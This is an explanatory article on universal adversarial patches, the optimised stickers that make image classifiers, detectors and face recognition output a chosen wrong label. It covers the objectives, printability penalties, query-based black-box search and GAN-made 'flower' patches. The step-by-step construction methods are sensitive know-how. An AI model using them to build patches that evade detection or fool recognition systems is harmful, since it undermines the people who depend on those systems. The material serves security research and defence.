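# Universal adversarial patches that dominate a vision model's attention, and their use against face and object recognition

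## What is a universal adversarial patch?

A universal adversarial patch is a small image that makes a computer vision model give a wrong answer when someone pastes it onto a photograph, or prints it and places it in front of a camera. An optimisation program chooses its pixels. It is "universal" because the same patch works on pictures its makers did not use to compute it. Researchers first built such patches against image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label, and later against face recognition, object detection and other systems. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) concludes from its literature review that patch attacks are effective for almost every computer vision task.

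*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a simple demonstration. The researchers photographed a banana and a notebook on a table and ran the picture through VGG16, a widely used image classifier. Its top label was "banana", with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, the top label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view. The sticker looked vaguely like a toaster, but the resemblance does not explain the result, because pasting an ordinary picture of a toaster into test images changed the label far less often than the computed patches did.

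### How a classifier arrives at a label

A photograph enters a classifier as a grid of numbers. For VGG16, the grid has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers in the later layers, which researchers call features, respond to patterns such as fur, a wheel or a curved yellow edge. The list of features for one location in the image is that location's feature vector.

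The last layer turns features into a raw score for each class, the logit. Writing $h$ for the final list of features, the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, with weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ that the network learned in training. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum runs over all classes, of which there are 1,000 in ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these experiments. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of "toaster" lowers the combined probability of the other classes. A confidence of 99% requires the toaster logit to exceed every other logit by at least 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99). A patch can open that gap by raising the toaster logit alone, without covering the banana or lowering its logit.

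VGG16 is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a pattern produces much the same response in the corner as in the centre, which helps a patch work wherever it is placed. A single filter covers only a few pixels, but later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so the area of the image that can influence one feature vector (its receptive field) grows with depth. The network combines all locations into one prediction only near the end. If the receptive fields are small, a patch can affect only a few feature vectors, and *PatchGuard* (2020) is a defence that relies on the attacker having to create abnormally high values in them.

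A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into a grid of squares and turning each square into a list of numbers, called a token. The model DeiT-S uses 196 squares, so each makes up about half a per cent of the input (*CaptionFool*, 2026). The tokens then exchange information through self-attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, using attention weights that sum to one. A square in one corner can therefore influence every other square from the first layer onward, whereas in a convolutional network its influence spreads outward layer by layer. Papers on transformers usually call the squares "patches" too, but calling them "tokens" avoids confusion with the attacker's patch.

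### Faint changes and visible patches

The patch is a kind of adversarial example, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign that label to $x + r$. For every network and sample they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Random noise is much less harmful. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after they added so much noise that people could barely read them, while computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero.

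The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an imperceptible change to the pixels. The paper explains this as the sum of many small effects. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, where the weights have average magnitude $m$, then shifting every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs, shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

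An adversarial patch spends its budget the other way round: it leaves most pixels alone and changes a few without limit. The two kinds of attack have different formulas, and *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a work on the image-and-text model CLIP, gives both. A perturbation of the whole image adds a pattern $\delta$ to the picture,

$$x' = x + \delta,$$

and the attacker keeps $\delta$ small. A patch replaces part of the picture:

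$$x' = m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x$$

Here $m$ is a mask, $p$ holds the patch's pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the simplest case, $m$ is one inside the patch and zero outside, so the patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

Brown and colleagues argue that a patch's visibility is often not a serious drawback for an attacker, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a passer-by who notices a strange sticker may take it for art. A patch can fit in a pocket and only needs to be placed somewhere in the scene, whereas altering every pixel requires control over the image file or everything in the shot. Defences designed for faint perturbations may also offer little protection against a large local one.

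### Where the idea came from

Universal adversarial patches build on three results from 2016. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can reuse one perturbation on many images. They computed a single faint pattern for each of six networks and added it to 50,000 ImageNet images that they had not used to compute it. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, but it changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the images, depending on the network. They normally used 10,000 images to compute a pattern, but for one network, GoogLeNet, 500 images, fewer than one per class, were enough to change more than 30% of the labels.

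Those patterns covered the whole picture, and the large-scale tests were digital. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether adversarial changes could survive outside the computer by printing adversarial images, photographing the sheets with a phone and classifying the cropped photographs. With the crudest method at its strongest setting, the classifier mislabelled about two-thirds of the photographed adversarial images, compared with about a fifth of the clean ones. Subtler changes were less effective after printing and photographing. One iterative method cut the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but accuracy rose to 60% on the photographs. Fine adjustments that depend on exact pixel values are easily lost in this process, which is a reason to expect bold, local changes to work better in the physical world.

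In the same year, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made face recognition networks misidentify people wearing printed eyeglass frames (*Accessorize to a Crime*). They made large changes but confined them to the frames, and each pair was made for one person's face. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the adversarial patch as a combination of this method with expectation over transformation, which optimises average success over many random conditions. For the patch, the conditions that vary are the image and the patch's position, size and rotation.

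### The terms, applied to the toaster sticker

The attack on the tabletop photograph was targeted, meaning the researchers chose "toaster" in advance and counted only that label as a success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. The whole-image patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were untargeted, but GoogLeNet still gave most of the altered images one of a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen.

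The sticker was also universal, unlike an image-specific patch, which is computed for one picture. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made both kinds for the classifier Inception v3. Each patch covered about 2% of the image and did not overlap the main object. When they shifted an image-specific patch by a single pixel, the original label returned with high confidence. To make a universal patch, they used a random picture from a set of 100 and a random location at each step of the optimisation. When they restricted the patch to valid pixel values, it made the chosen class the top label in 74.1% of trials on 100 new pictures. A universal patch is meant to work across pictures and locations, but a single patch rarely succeeds on all of them.

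A patch that works across images is harder to make than one tailored to a single image, and this is still true for newer models. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) attacked models that take both pictures and text, and found universal patches much harder to achieve under the same budget because the sensitive regions lie in different places in different images. Success rates for image-specific patches are therefore a poor guide to how well a universal patch will work.

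An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the model's architecture and learned weights, and black-box otherwise. White-box access lets the attacker calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the output. The toaster demonstration was white-box because Brown and colleagues computed the sticker on five ImageNet networks at once, including VGG16. It is evidence that a patch survives printing and photography, but it didn't test whether the patch works on models it wasn't computed on.

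A patch transfers when it fools a model that was not used to compute it. The same researchers tested this by training a patch on four of the networks and trying it on the fifth. They also pointed a third-party phone app at a printed patch and saw some transfer, but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the picture. Black-box attacks can rely on transfer, or they can query the model repeatedly and learn from its outputs. PatchAttack takes the second approach, using reinforcement learning, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) contrasts it with the early white-box patches.

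### Three meanings of "attention"

Brown and colleagues suggested that a patch determines the model's output because it is far more salient than anything in the real world. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct in training, so the network has to learn to pick out the most "salient" one. The 2017 paper stated this explanation as a belief and did not measure salience. VGG16 has no attention mechanism, though many writers say that the patch captures the model's attention. Later work uses the word "attention" for three different quantities.

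The feature norm is the length of the feature vector at a location (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and it measures how strongly the network responds there. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that universal patches usually produce feature vectors with very large norms in convolutional networks. Since logits are weighted sums of features, a very long vector from one spot can outweigh many ordinary ones. Which class this favors also depends on the vector's direction.

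"Attention" can also mean the bright region of a heat map. After a network has produced its answer, explanation methods such as Grad-CAM estimate which parts of the image mattered for a given label and display the estimate as a coloured overlay. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), Grad-CAM highlighted an ordinary adversarial patch very strongly. The researchers then optimised patches both to produce the wrong label and to keep the heat map dark at the patch's location. Only the pixels under the patch had changed, so a map that is dark there cannot show the cause of the error.

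Attention weights exist only in models with attention layers, such as transformers. They are part of the computation that produces the answer, and anyone with white-box access can read them. A high weight shows that one token draws heavily on another, but not how that information affects the final label. *CaptionFool* describes an attack called Patch-Fool that alters the pixels of a single token without limit to disrupt self-attention. Patch-Fool customises its perturbations to each image, so it is evidence about image-specific patches and only indirectly about universal ones.

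These measures can disagree. Karmon and colleagues tested the salience explanation on 2,800 pictures, each with a universal patch in the bottom right corner. For each picture, they calculated which pixels would have to change to undo the wrong label and located the patch-sized window where those changes were greatest. Across eight variants of the test, that window overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases. A window placed at random would overlap the patch about 2.7% of the time, so six of the variants scored below chance, even though the patches usually determined the label.

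Karmon and colleagues took this as a sign that the network does not treat the patch as salient. That may go too far, because their test finds the places where small changes would most efficiently correct the answer, which need not be the places that caused the error. If a patch drives some features very high, small adjustments to it might help less than sharpening the real object's outline. Karmon and colleagues did not measure feature norms, so a patch could produce enormous feature vectors and still barely show up on their map.

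## How is a patch optimised to work on any image?

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until it labels a collection of pictures correctly. To compute a patch, researchers use the same machinery but freeze the weights. A program adjusts the patch's pixels until the network gives the chosen wrong label to as many pictures as possible. For a targeted patch, the procedure runs like this:

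1. Fill the patch with random pixels.
2. Draw a picture from a set of training images.
3. Choose a position, size and rotation at random, and paste the patch into the picture that way.
4. Run the result through the network and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the target class.
5. Work backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find how a small change to each patch pixel would raise or lower that number. Together, these sensitivities form the gradient.
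6. Change each patch pixel slightly in the direction that raises the number.
7. Reset any colour value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one.
8. Return to step 2 with a new picture and a new placement.

Most programs process several pictures at once and average their gradients before changing the patch. The patch can start as plain grey or as an existing image, as in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a work on fooling the cameras of autonomous cars. Karmon and colleagues stopped the optimisation once the target class had reached a probability of at least 0.9 on 30 draws in a row.

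Limiting the patch to valid colours in step 7 makes it less effective. Karmon and colleagues also made universal patches without this limit, using values that no screen or printer can reproduce, and fed them to the network directly as numbers. Those patches made the target class the top label in 89% of trials on new pictures, compared with 74.1% for patches with valid colours.

### The objective

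Brown and colleagues describe the pasting with a patch application operator, $A(p, x, l, t)$. It applies a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch $p$, and then places the result in the image $x$ at location $l$. They look for the patch with the highest value of

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the target class, and $\Pr(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ is the softmax probability that the network assigns to it for the patched picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of the training image $x$, the location $l$ and the transformation $t$, where $t$ is drawn from a chosen distribution $T$. There are too many combinations to try them all, so each pass through the loop estimates the gradient from a few random draws. Over thousands of passes, the errors in these estimates largely cancel out.

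In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use an objective of the same form for a patch that attacks palmprint recognition. They explain that averaging over images makes the patch universal, while averaging over transformations makes it robust to changes in how the camera captures it.

Optimising the same formula over only one picture and one location produces an image-specific patch, whose effect can depend on the pixels around it. When Karmon and colleagues moved such a patch to another picture, it failed unless they moved a border of the original picture with it. A universal patch is placed in new surroundings at every optimisation step, so changes that help in only one setting tend to average out.

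### Passing the gradient through the paste

Step 5 requires the pasting to be differentiable, meaning that a small change to a patch pixel causes a small change in the patched picture that the program can calculate. The workshop version of the paper by Brown and colleagues writes the operation with the mask $m$ introduced earlier, and transforms it together with the patch:

$$t(m \odot p) + t(1 - m) \odot x$$

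In this version, $t$ also moves the patch to the chosen location. Without rotation or resizing, each patch pixel becomes exactly one pixel of the picture, so the two have the same gradient. The pixels outside the patch do not depend on it, so they add nothing to its gradient.

Rotation and resizing are a little harder, because the new pixels fall between the old ones. A common solution is bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, gave the gradients for this operation because they needed them to train a network module that rotates and crops its own input.

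Suppose a new pixel lands a quarter of a pixel to the right of one patch pixel and half a pixel below it. The four patch pixels around it then have weights of 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. If the gradient at the new pixel is 8, they receive gradients of 3, 1, 3 and 1. The program needs no gradient for the position, size or angle, because it draws those at random rather than optimising them.

### Why the objective uses a logarithm

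The logarithm favours patches that work on every picture over patches that work extremely well on some. Take two patches and three pictures, with these probabilities for the target class:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 | −1.54 |
| Patch B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

Patch A has the higher mean probability but fails on the third picture. Patch B succeeds on all three, since a probability of 0.60 leaves at most 0.40 for any other class. Patch B also has the higher mean log-probability, because raising the probability on one picture from 0.60 to 0.99 adds only 0.50 to the logarithm, while lowering it from 0.60 to 0.01 subtracts 4.09.

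The logarithm also helps at the start of training. As the target logit rises, the target's probability $q$ grows at the rate $q(1 - q)$, but $\log q$ grows at the rate $1 - q$. If a random patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.001, the first rate is about 0.001 and the second is 0.999, so without the logarithm the objective would barely improve at first. Once the probability on a picture reaches 0.99, the second rate falls to 0.01, and most of the gradient comes from pictures on which the patch still fails. The formula in the 2017 paper includes the logarithm, although a figure caption gives the goal as expected probability.

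A higher mean log-probability does not always mean a higher success rate. A patch that gives the target class a probability of 0.99 on nine pictures and one in a million on a tenth has a mean log-probability of −1.39. A patch that gives it 0.30 on all ten scores better, at −1.20, even though another class may still rank first on every picture. A few pictures with tiny target probabilities can therefore pull the optimisation away from the patch that would fool the model on the most pictures.

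### Expectation over transformation

The averaging over random conditions comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who called it expectation over transformation. Ordinary adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye and colleagues therefore optimised the average result over many versions of the image that a camera might record. For an original image $x$, an altered version $x'$ and a target class $y_t$, they maximised

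$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon$$

where $d$ measures how different the two versions look. The program draws new transformations at each step and computes the gradient through them. With this method, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints.

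Brown and colleagues dropped the limit on visible difference, because a patch need not resemble what it covers, and also averaged over many pictures when optimising the patch. The pattern on Athalye and colleagues' turtle works across viewpoints but was made for one object. A pattern that works across pictures may not work across viewpoints either, because Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that universal whole-image perturbations were not inherently robust to transformations.

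The attacker must choose which transformations to include. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees each way, sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, small changes in brightness and some noise. For printed objects, they allowed much larger changes in lighting, multiplying the brightness by between 0.5 and 2. *AdvScene* (2026), which covers how to evaluate patches across scenes, uses similar ranges, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 12 pixels and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original.

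The method doesn't guarantee that a patch will work outside the range of transformations used to optimise it. The printable toaster sticker came with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the image. An attacker can already change a patch's pixels without limit, so widening the range would probably mean accepting a larger patch or a lower success rate. In the extreme case, no pattern can work under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random one.

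### Other losses

The quantity that the program tries to improve, or its negative, is called the loss. Karmon and colleagues used the difference between two logits:

$$z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{source}}$$

The source is the class the network assigned to the clean image, so each step pushes the prediction towards the target and away from the original label. Softmax makes each class's output depend on the scores of all the classes, and Karmon and colleagues report that using the logits, the scores before softmax, speeds up convergence. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends logits, because they vary mostly linearly, while losses computed after softmax can vary exponentially.

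For a universal patch, a plain logit difference has a weakness: it keeps rewarding progress on pictures that the patch has already won. Leads of 20, 20 and −5 on three pictures average 11.7, which beats leads of 5, 5 and 5, although the first patch fails on one picture. One of the seven objectives listed in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) avoids this:

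$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

The program minimises this value, which reaches zero once the target class $t$ scores higher than every other class. From then on, the picture no longer affects the patch. Carlini and Wagner designed the loss for making faint changes to single images, but *AdvScene* uses a targeted margin loss from the same work to optimise its patches.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) describes a small change to the original method that produces an untargeted patch. The true label replaces the target and the sign is reversed, so that the program lowers the probability of the correct class. But with the sign reversed, the logarithm no longer gives higher scores to patches that work evenly across images. A patch that cuts the correct class's probability to one in a million on one image and leaves it at 0.99 on two others scores 4.61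 on average, while a patch that cuts it to 0.10 on all three, with another class in the lead each time, scores only 2.30. A capped margin loss avoids this problem too.

To make a patch work on several networks, the program adds up their losses. Brown and colleagues did this for the toaster sticker, and Pintor and colleagues did it with three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet). Using the sum makes the patch less likely to rely on a quirk of one network, much as averaging over pictures makes it less likely to rely on one background.

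### Patches that survive a printer

Nothing in the basic objective prevents the program from choosing fine, noisy textures or colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Sharif and colleagues added penalties for both when they designed their eyeglass frames, and later work took them over. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used them for a patch that hides people from a person detector. The first is total variation, which measures roughness:

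$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{a_{i,j}^2 + b_{i,j}^2}$$

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $a_{i,j}$ is its difference from the neighbour in the next row, and $b_{i,j}$ its difference from the neighbour in the next column. A patch of one solid colour scores zero, while a black-and-white checkerboard of single pixels scores about 1.4 per pixel. The second penalty is the non-printability score:

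$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p_{\text{patch}} \in p} \; \min_{c_{\text{print}} \in C} \left| p_{\text{patch}} - c_{\text{print}} \right|$$

The non-printability score $L_{nps}$ adds up the distance from each patch pixel to the closest colour in a set $C$ of printable colours. Thys and colleagues minimised $\alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$, where $L_{tv}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and $L_{obj}$ is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. They set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by experiment. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also uses both penalties. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) explains that smoothness is useful because printing reduces contrast and can erase local detail.

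Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so they included random colour errors among the transformations, and the optimisation found patterns that tolerated them. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, instead trains a small neural network to predict how printing and photographing will change the colours, and applies those predictions while optimising the patch. Brown and colleagues used neither method, and they suggest this may be one reason their printed patch did poorly on a third-party phone app.

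### Patches in disguise

An attacker may also want the patch to look harmless. Brown and colleagues proposed a limit on how far each pixel may move from a chosen starting image:

$$\|p - p_{orig}\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single value in the patch. The experiment instead penalised the overall distance from a tie-dye pattern and gave the patch the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its power but had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues read the results as showing that a plain patch needed about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, and a disguised one about 35%.

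A universal patch can imitate a sticker or a piece of art, but it cannot blend into a background its makers have never seen. Blending requires a patch made for a specific image. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) starts from the original pixels of one photograph and penalises each change according to how easily people would notice it. The penalty is small in busy textures, so the program can make larger changes there.

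### What the attacker needs

The standard method relies on gradients, so it needs white-box access to the model, but it needs few pictures. Pintor and colleagues used 20 for each patch, each from a different class. A targeted attack with Brown and colleagues' objective doesn't need labelled pictures, because the only class in the formula is the target. Thys and colleagues used the detector they were attacking to find the people in their pictures, so an attacker could use unlabelled footage from the place where the patch will appear.

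Optimising a patch takes a moderate amount of computation, but the attacker does it only once and can then use the patch on other pictures without further optimisation. Pintor and colleagues went through their 20 pictures 5,000 times with three networks, which comes to 300,000 runs for one patch of 50 by 50 pixels. They published ten finished patches so that others could test a model without repeating the work. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that used 3,500 updates, each averaging the gradients from eight random draws.

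### When only queries are possible

An attacker who lacks the model's weights and does not want to rely on transfer has to query the model. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes systems that return class scores from those that return only a label. With scores, the attacker can still measure the loss but has to find by trial which changes improve it.

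One way to optimise a patch is to estimate the gradient by changing the patch slightly and observing how the model's scores respond. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take thousands of queries for a single update. Practical methods change many numbers at once, which gives a rougher estimate. Random search uses no gradients. It changes the patch at random and keeps each change only if the loss falls.

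*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used random search to make targeted universal patches. It repaints small squares within the patch and measures the average loss on 30 training pictures, with the patch at a random location in each. It keeps the same pictures and locations for 10,000 queries so that an easier set of pictures isn't mistaken for a better patch. Then it draws new ones to avoid fitting the patch to those 30.

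With 100,000 queries per patch, their best variant reached the target class in 72.9% of trials on a VGG network, compared with 45.8% for the better of two gradient-estimation methods. Patches computed on a ResNet and transferred to VGG succeeded in at most 3.3% of trials. This last comparison puts transfer at a disadvantage because the patches came from a single substitute network rather than several.

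Random transformations increase the number of queries, because the attacker has to test each candidate patch under several conditions. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), each candidate needed five randomly transformed samples. Gradient-free search is also useful when part of the attack is not differentiable. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch for infrared cameras whose rendering and warping steps block the gradient, so an evolutionary algorithm searches for the patch's parameters.

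Systems that return only a label are harder to attack. Most small changes to a patch don't change the label, so the attacker cannot tell whether they helped. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) reports that earlier patch attacks, designed for systems that return scores, perform poorly in this setting.

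## How can a patch be built from features the model has learned?

The optimisation described so far sets the colour of every patch pixel separately. This usually produces a busy texture with few recognisable objects. A person who studies the patch learns that the model can fail, but not much about why.

Learned features can be used in two ways to build a patch. A program can adjust the internal features of an image generator, a second network that draws the patch, instead of adjusting pixels directly. Or it can adjust pixels but score each patch by how it changes the attacked model's intermediate features, rather than by the model's final answer. Using a generator mostly changes how the patch looks, while scoring by features mostly changes how well it works on other models.

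### Searching inside an image generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is a real photograph or generated. The generator builds the picture through a series of layers, so changing one number in an early layer can alter a shape or texture across many pixels.

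Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used a generator called BigGAN to draw patches against the classifier ResNet50. Their program adds a change $\delta$ to the output of an internal layer of BigGAN, along with slight changes to the generator's input, and BigGAN turns the altered features into a square picture. From there the program uses expectation over transformation as before, but it carries the gradient back past the paste and through the generator to update $\delta$. The generator's weights stay fixed, like the classifier's. The objective has two parts:

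$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the attacked classifier, and $A$ is the patch application operator from the previous section, applied to the generated patch. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the negative of the log-probability that Brown and colleagues maximised, so the attack itself has the same goal as before. The second part controls the patch's appearance:

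$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 TV + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}[D(P)] + \lambda_3 H[C'(P)] - \lambda_4 L_{\text{x-ent}}[C'(P),\, y_{\text{targ}}]$$

$P$ is the patch on its own, enlarged to the size of a full picture, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. The four terms work as follows:

- $TV$ is total variation, the roughness penalty from the previous section.
- The second term is small when the discriminator $D$ rates the patch as a real photograph.
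- $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities from another classifier, $C'$. It is zero when $C'$ gives all its probability to one class, and about 6.9 when it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 classes. Minimising it favours a patch that looks like some definite thing.
- The last term has a minus sign, so the loss falls when $C'$ finds the target class unlikely.

A patch with a low total loss makes the attacked classifier label a scene "fly" when the patch is placed in it, but on its own the patch looks like a real object other than a fly. The program finds this disguise automatically. Casper and colleagues wanted the disguise mainly to show people which realistic features can cause mistakes, rather than to fool human observers. For $C'$ they used networks trained on adversarial images, because the resulting patches were easier to interpret.

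They also tried changing a block of features inside a generated picture, and cutting out the altered area as an irregularly shaped patch. The square patches generally worked best.

### How the patches performed

In their main test, Casper and colleagues limited each patch to one sixteenth of the image and chose target classes at random. They compared seven versions of the method, including the full version, some without one or more of the disguise terms, and one that optimised pixels directly with no disguise terms, as Brown and colleagues had done. For each version, they generated universal patches until they had 250 that ResNet50 did not assign to the target class when the patch was shown alone. They then measured the average confidence in the target class over 100 images per patch. The pixel version was the weakest of the seven.

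That result shows that a generator helps to make patches that are both strong and disguised, but it is weaker evidence about which method makes the strongest patch overall. A pixel patch did not count if ResNet50 recognised it as the target class, however strong it was. The pixel patches also started from a generated picture instead of random noise.

Ordinary photographs of the target class had almost no effect when used as patches. Casper and colleagues found that shrunken photographs produced a mean confidence in that class of only 0.0024, and patches cut from the centre of such photographs produced 0.0018. Confidence spread evenly over 1,000 classes would be 0.001 for each.

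The disguises were imperfect. One patch meant to produce the label "pufferfish" showed a crane, and ResNet50 classified it as a crane at full size. But the bird's colours and markings resembled a pufferfish's, and Casper and colleagues suspect that these stand out more when the patch is shrunk and the crane's finer details fade.

For a physical test, they made 100 more disguised patches, printed only the ten with the highest digital confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The mean confidence in the target class over the 90 photographs was 0.312, a drop of less than 50% from the digital result. The standard deviation was 0.318, so confidence varied greatly between photographs.

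To test transfer, Casper and colleagues computed patches on seven networks together and tried them on a separate ResNet50. Many failed, but what they call a sizable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1. They show the best five of 64. Two of the seven networks were also ResNet50s, with different training, so the patches were computed partly on the attacked model's architecture.

### Flowers that work as patches

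In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) let the program change less. They trained a small GAN on 945 pictures of flowers from an image search, then adjusted only the 128 numbers at the generator's input. The generator's layers stay fixed, so it still draws every patch the program finds as a flower.

The search begins with a random list of 128 numbers. The generator turns the list into an image of a flower, and the program removes the background and pastes the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of images. It then shifts each number by 0.01 in the direction that makes the target class more likely and the original class less likely. After 20 rounds without success, it starts again from a new random list. When a flower fools the classifier on enough of the batch, the program tests it on a separate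 set of images.

Doan and colleagues needed only 100 images to find their flower patches. They tested four of them, on three networks, against all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each patch produced its target class on 94% to 95% of the images. The patches were large, covering 10% to 20% of the picture. One flower aimed at "conch" worked at nine positions, with success rates between 92% and 97%.

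Neither the area a patch covers nor a general bias towards flowers explains the attack. Doan and colleagues tested 256 randomly chosen flowers, as well as plain colour patches, on a set of 1,000 images. The error rate was 21% without a patch, 25% with a plain colour patch and 30% with a random flower. These untargeted rates count any wrong label, yet they are far below the computed flowers' targeted success rate, which counts only the label the attacker chose.

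Doan and colleagues tested transfer only as an untargeted attack and reported success rates from 36% to over 60%, depending on the networks. The same control makes these results look weaker, because 36% is not far above the error rate that an ordinary flower causes.

In a survey, 250 people judged the flower patches natural-looking in 90% of their votes, compared with 12% for patches made by Brown and colleagues' method. In a second survey, real photographs of flowers scored 97% and generated flowers just under 90%. Doan and colleagues also printed their patches and filmed them in several settings, and over 90% of the frames were classified as the target class.

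Patches that look natural need to cover more of the image. When Doan and colleagues also let the program change the generator's weights, the patches stopped looking like flowers but could shrink to 2% of the image. Across 14 target classes, these small patches succeeded in 98.1% of trials on Inception v3, compared with 74.1% for the universal patches of Karmon and colleagues.

### Copy/paste attacks

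A patch with recognisable content suggests a hypothesis about the model. Casper and colleagues made patches that caused a model to classify pictures of bees as flies, and many of these patches showed coloured circles. Perhaps the model had learned to associate a bee next to coloured balls with flies. But the circles could also be incidental, and some fine pattern that people overlook could cause the misclassification.

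To test the hypothesis with a copy/paste attack, a researcher finds a natural object that resembles the motif in the patches, pastes an ordinary photograph of it into a new image, and checks whether the model makes the predicted mistake. The photograph was not optimised, so it cannot contain a hidden pattern left over from the optimisation. The idea is older than these patches. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), pasting in a picture of a baseball changes a classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

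Casper and colleagues used a traffic light for the coloured circles. ResNet50 originally labelled one picture "bee" with 55% confidence. After they pasted in the traffic light, it labelled the picture "fly" with 97% confidence. In a similar attack, blue objects changed the label from "Indian elephant" to "African elephant".

The patches behind these attacks are universal only within a class, because the program optimised them only over pictures of bees. This restriction seems to matter, since Casper and colleagues found little that looked like a traffic light when they generated pictures from scratch to maximise the model's score for "fly". The association they exploited between traffic lights and flies may therefore hold only when a bee is already in the picture and the model has to distinguish between two similar insects.

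The traffic light is good evidence that the patches revealed something real about the model, because a person used them to predict an unlikely mistake. But it doesn't establish which property of the traffic light matters, since it has round lights, bright colours and a dark casing, and also covers part of the scene. The model was also far from certain about the bee to begin with.

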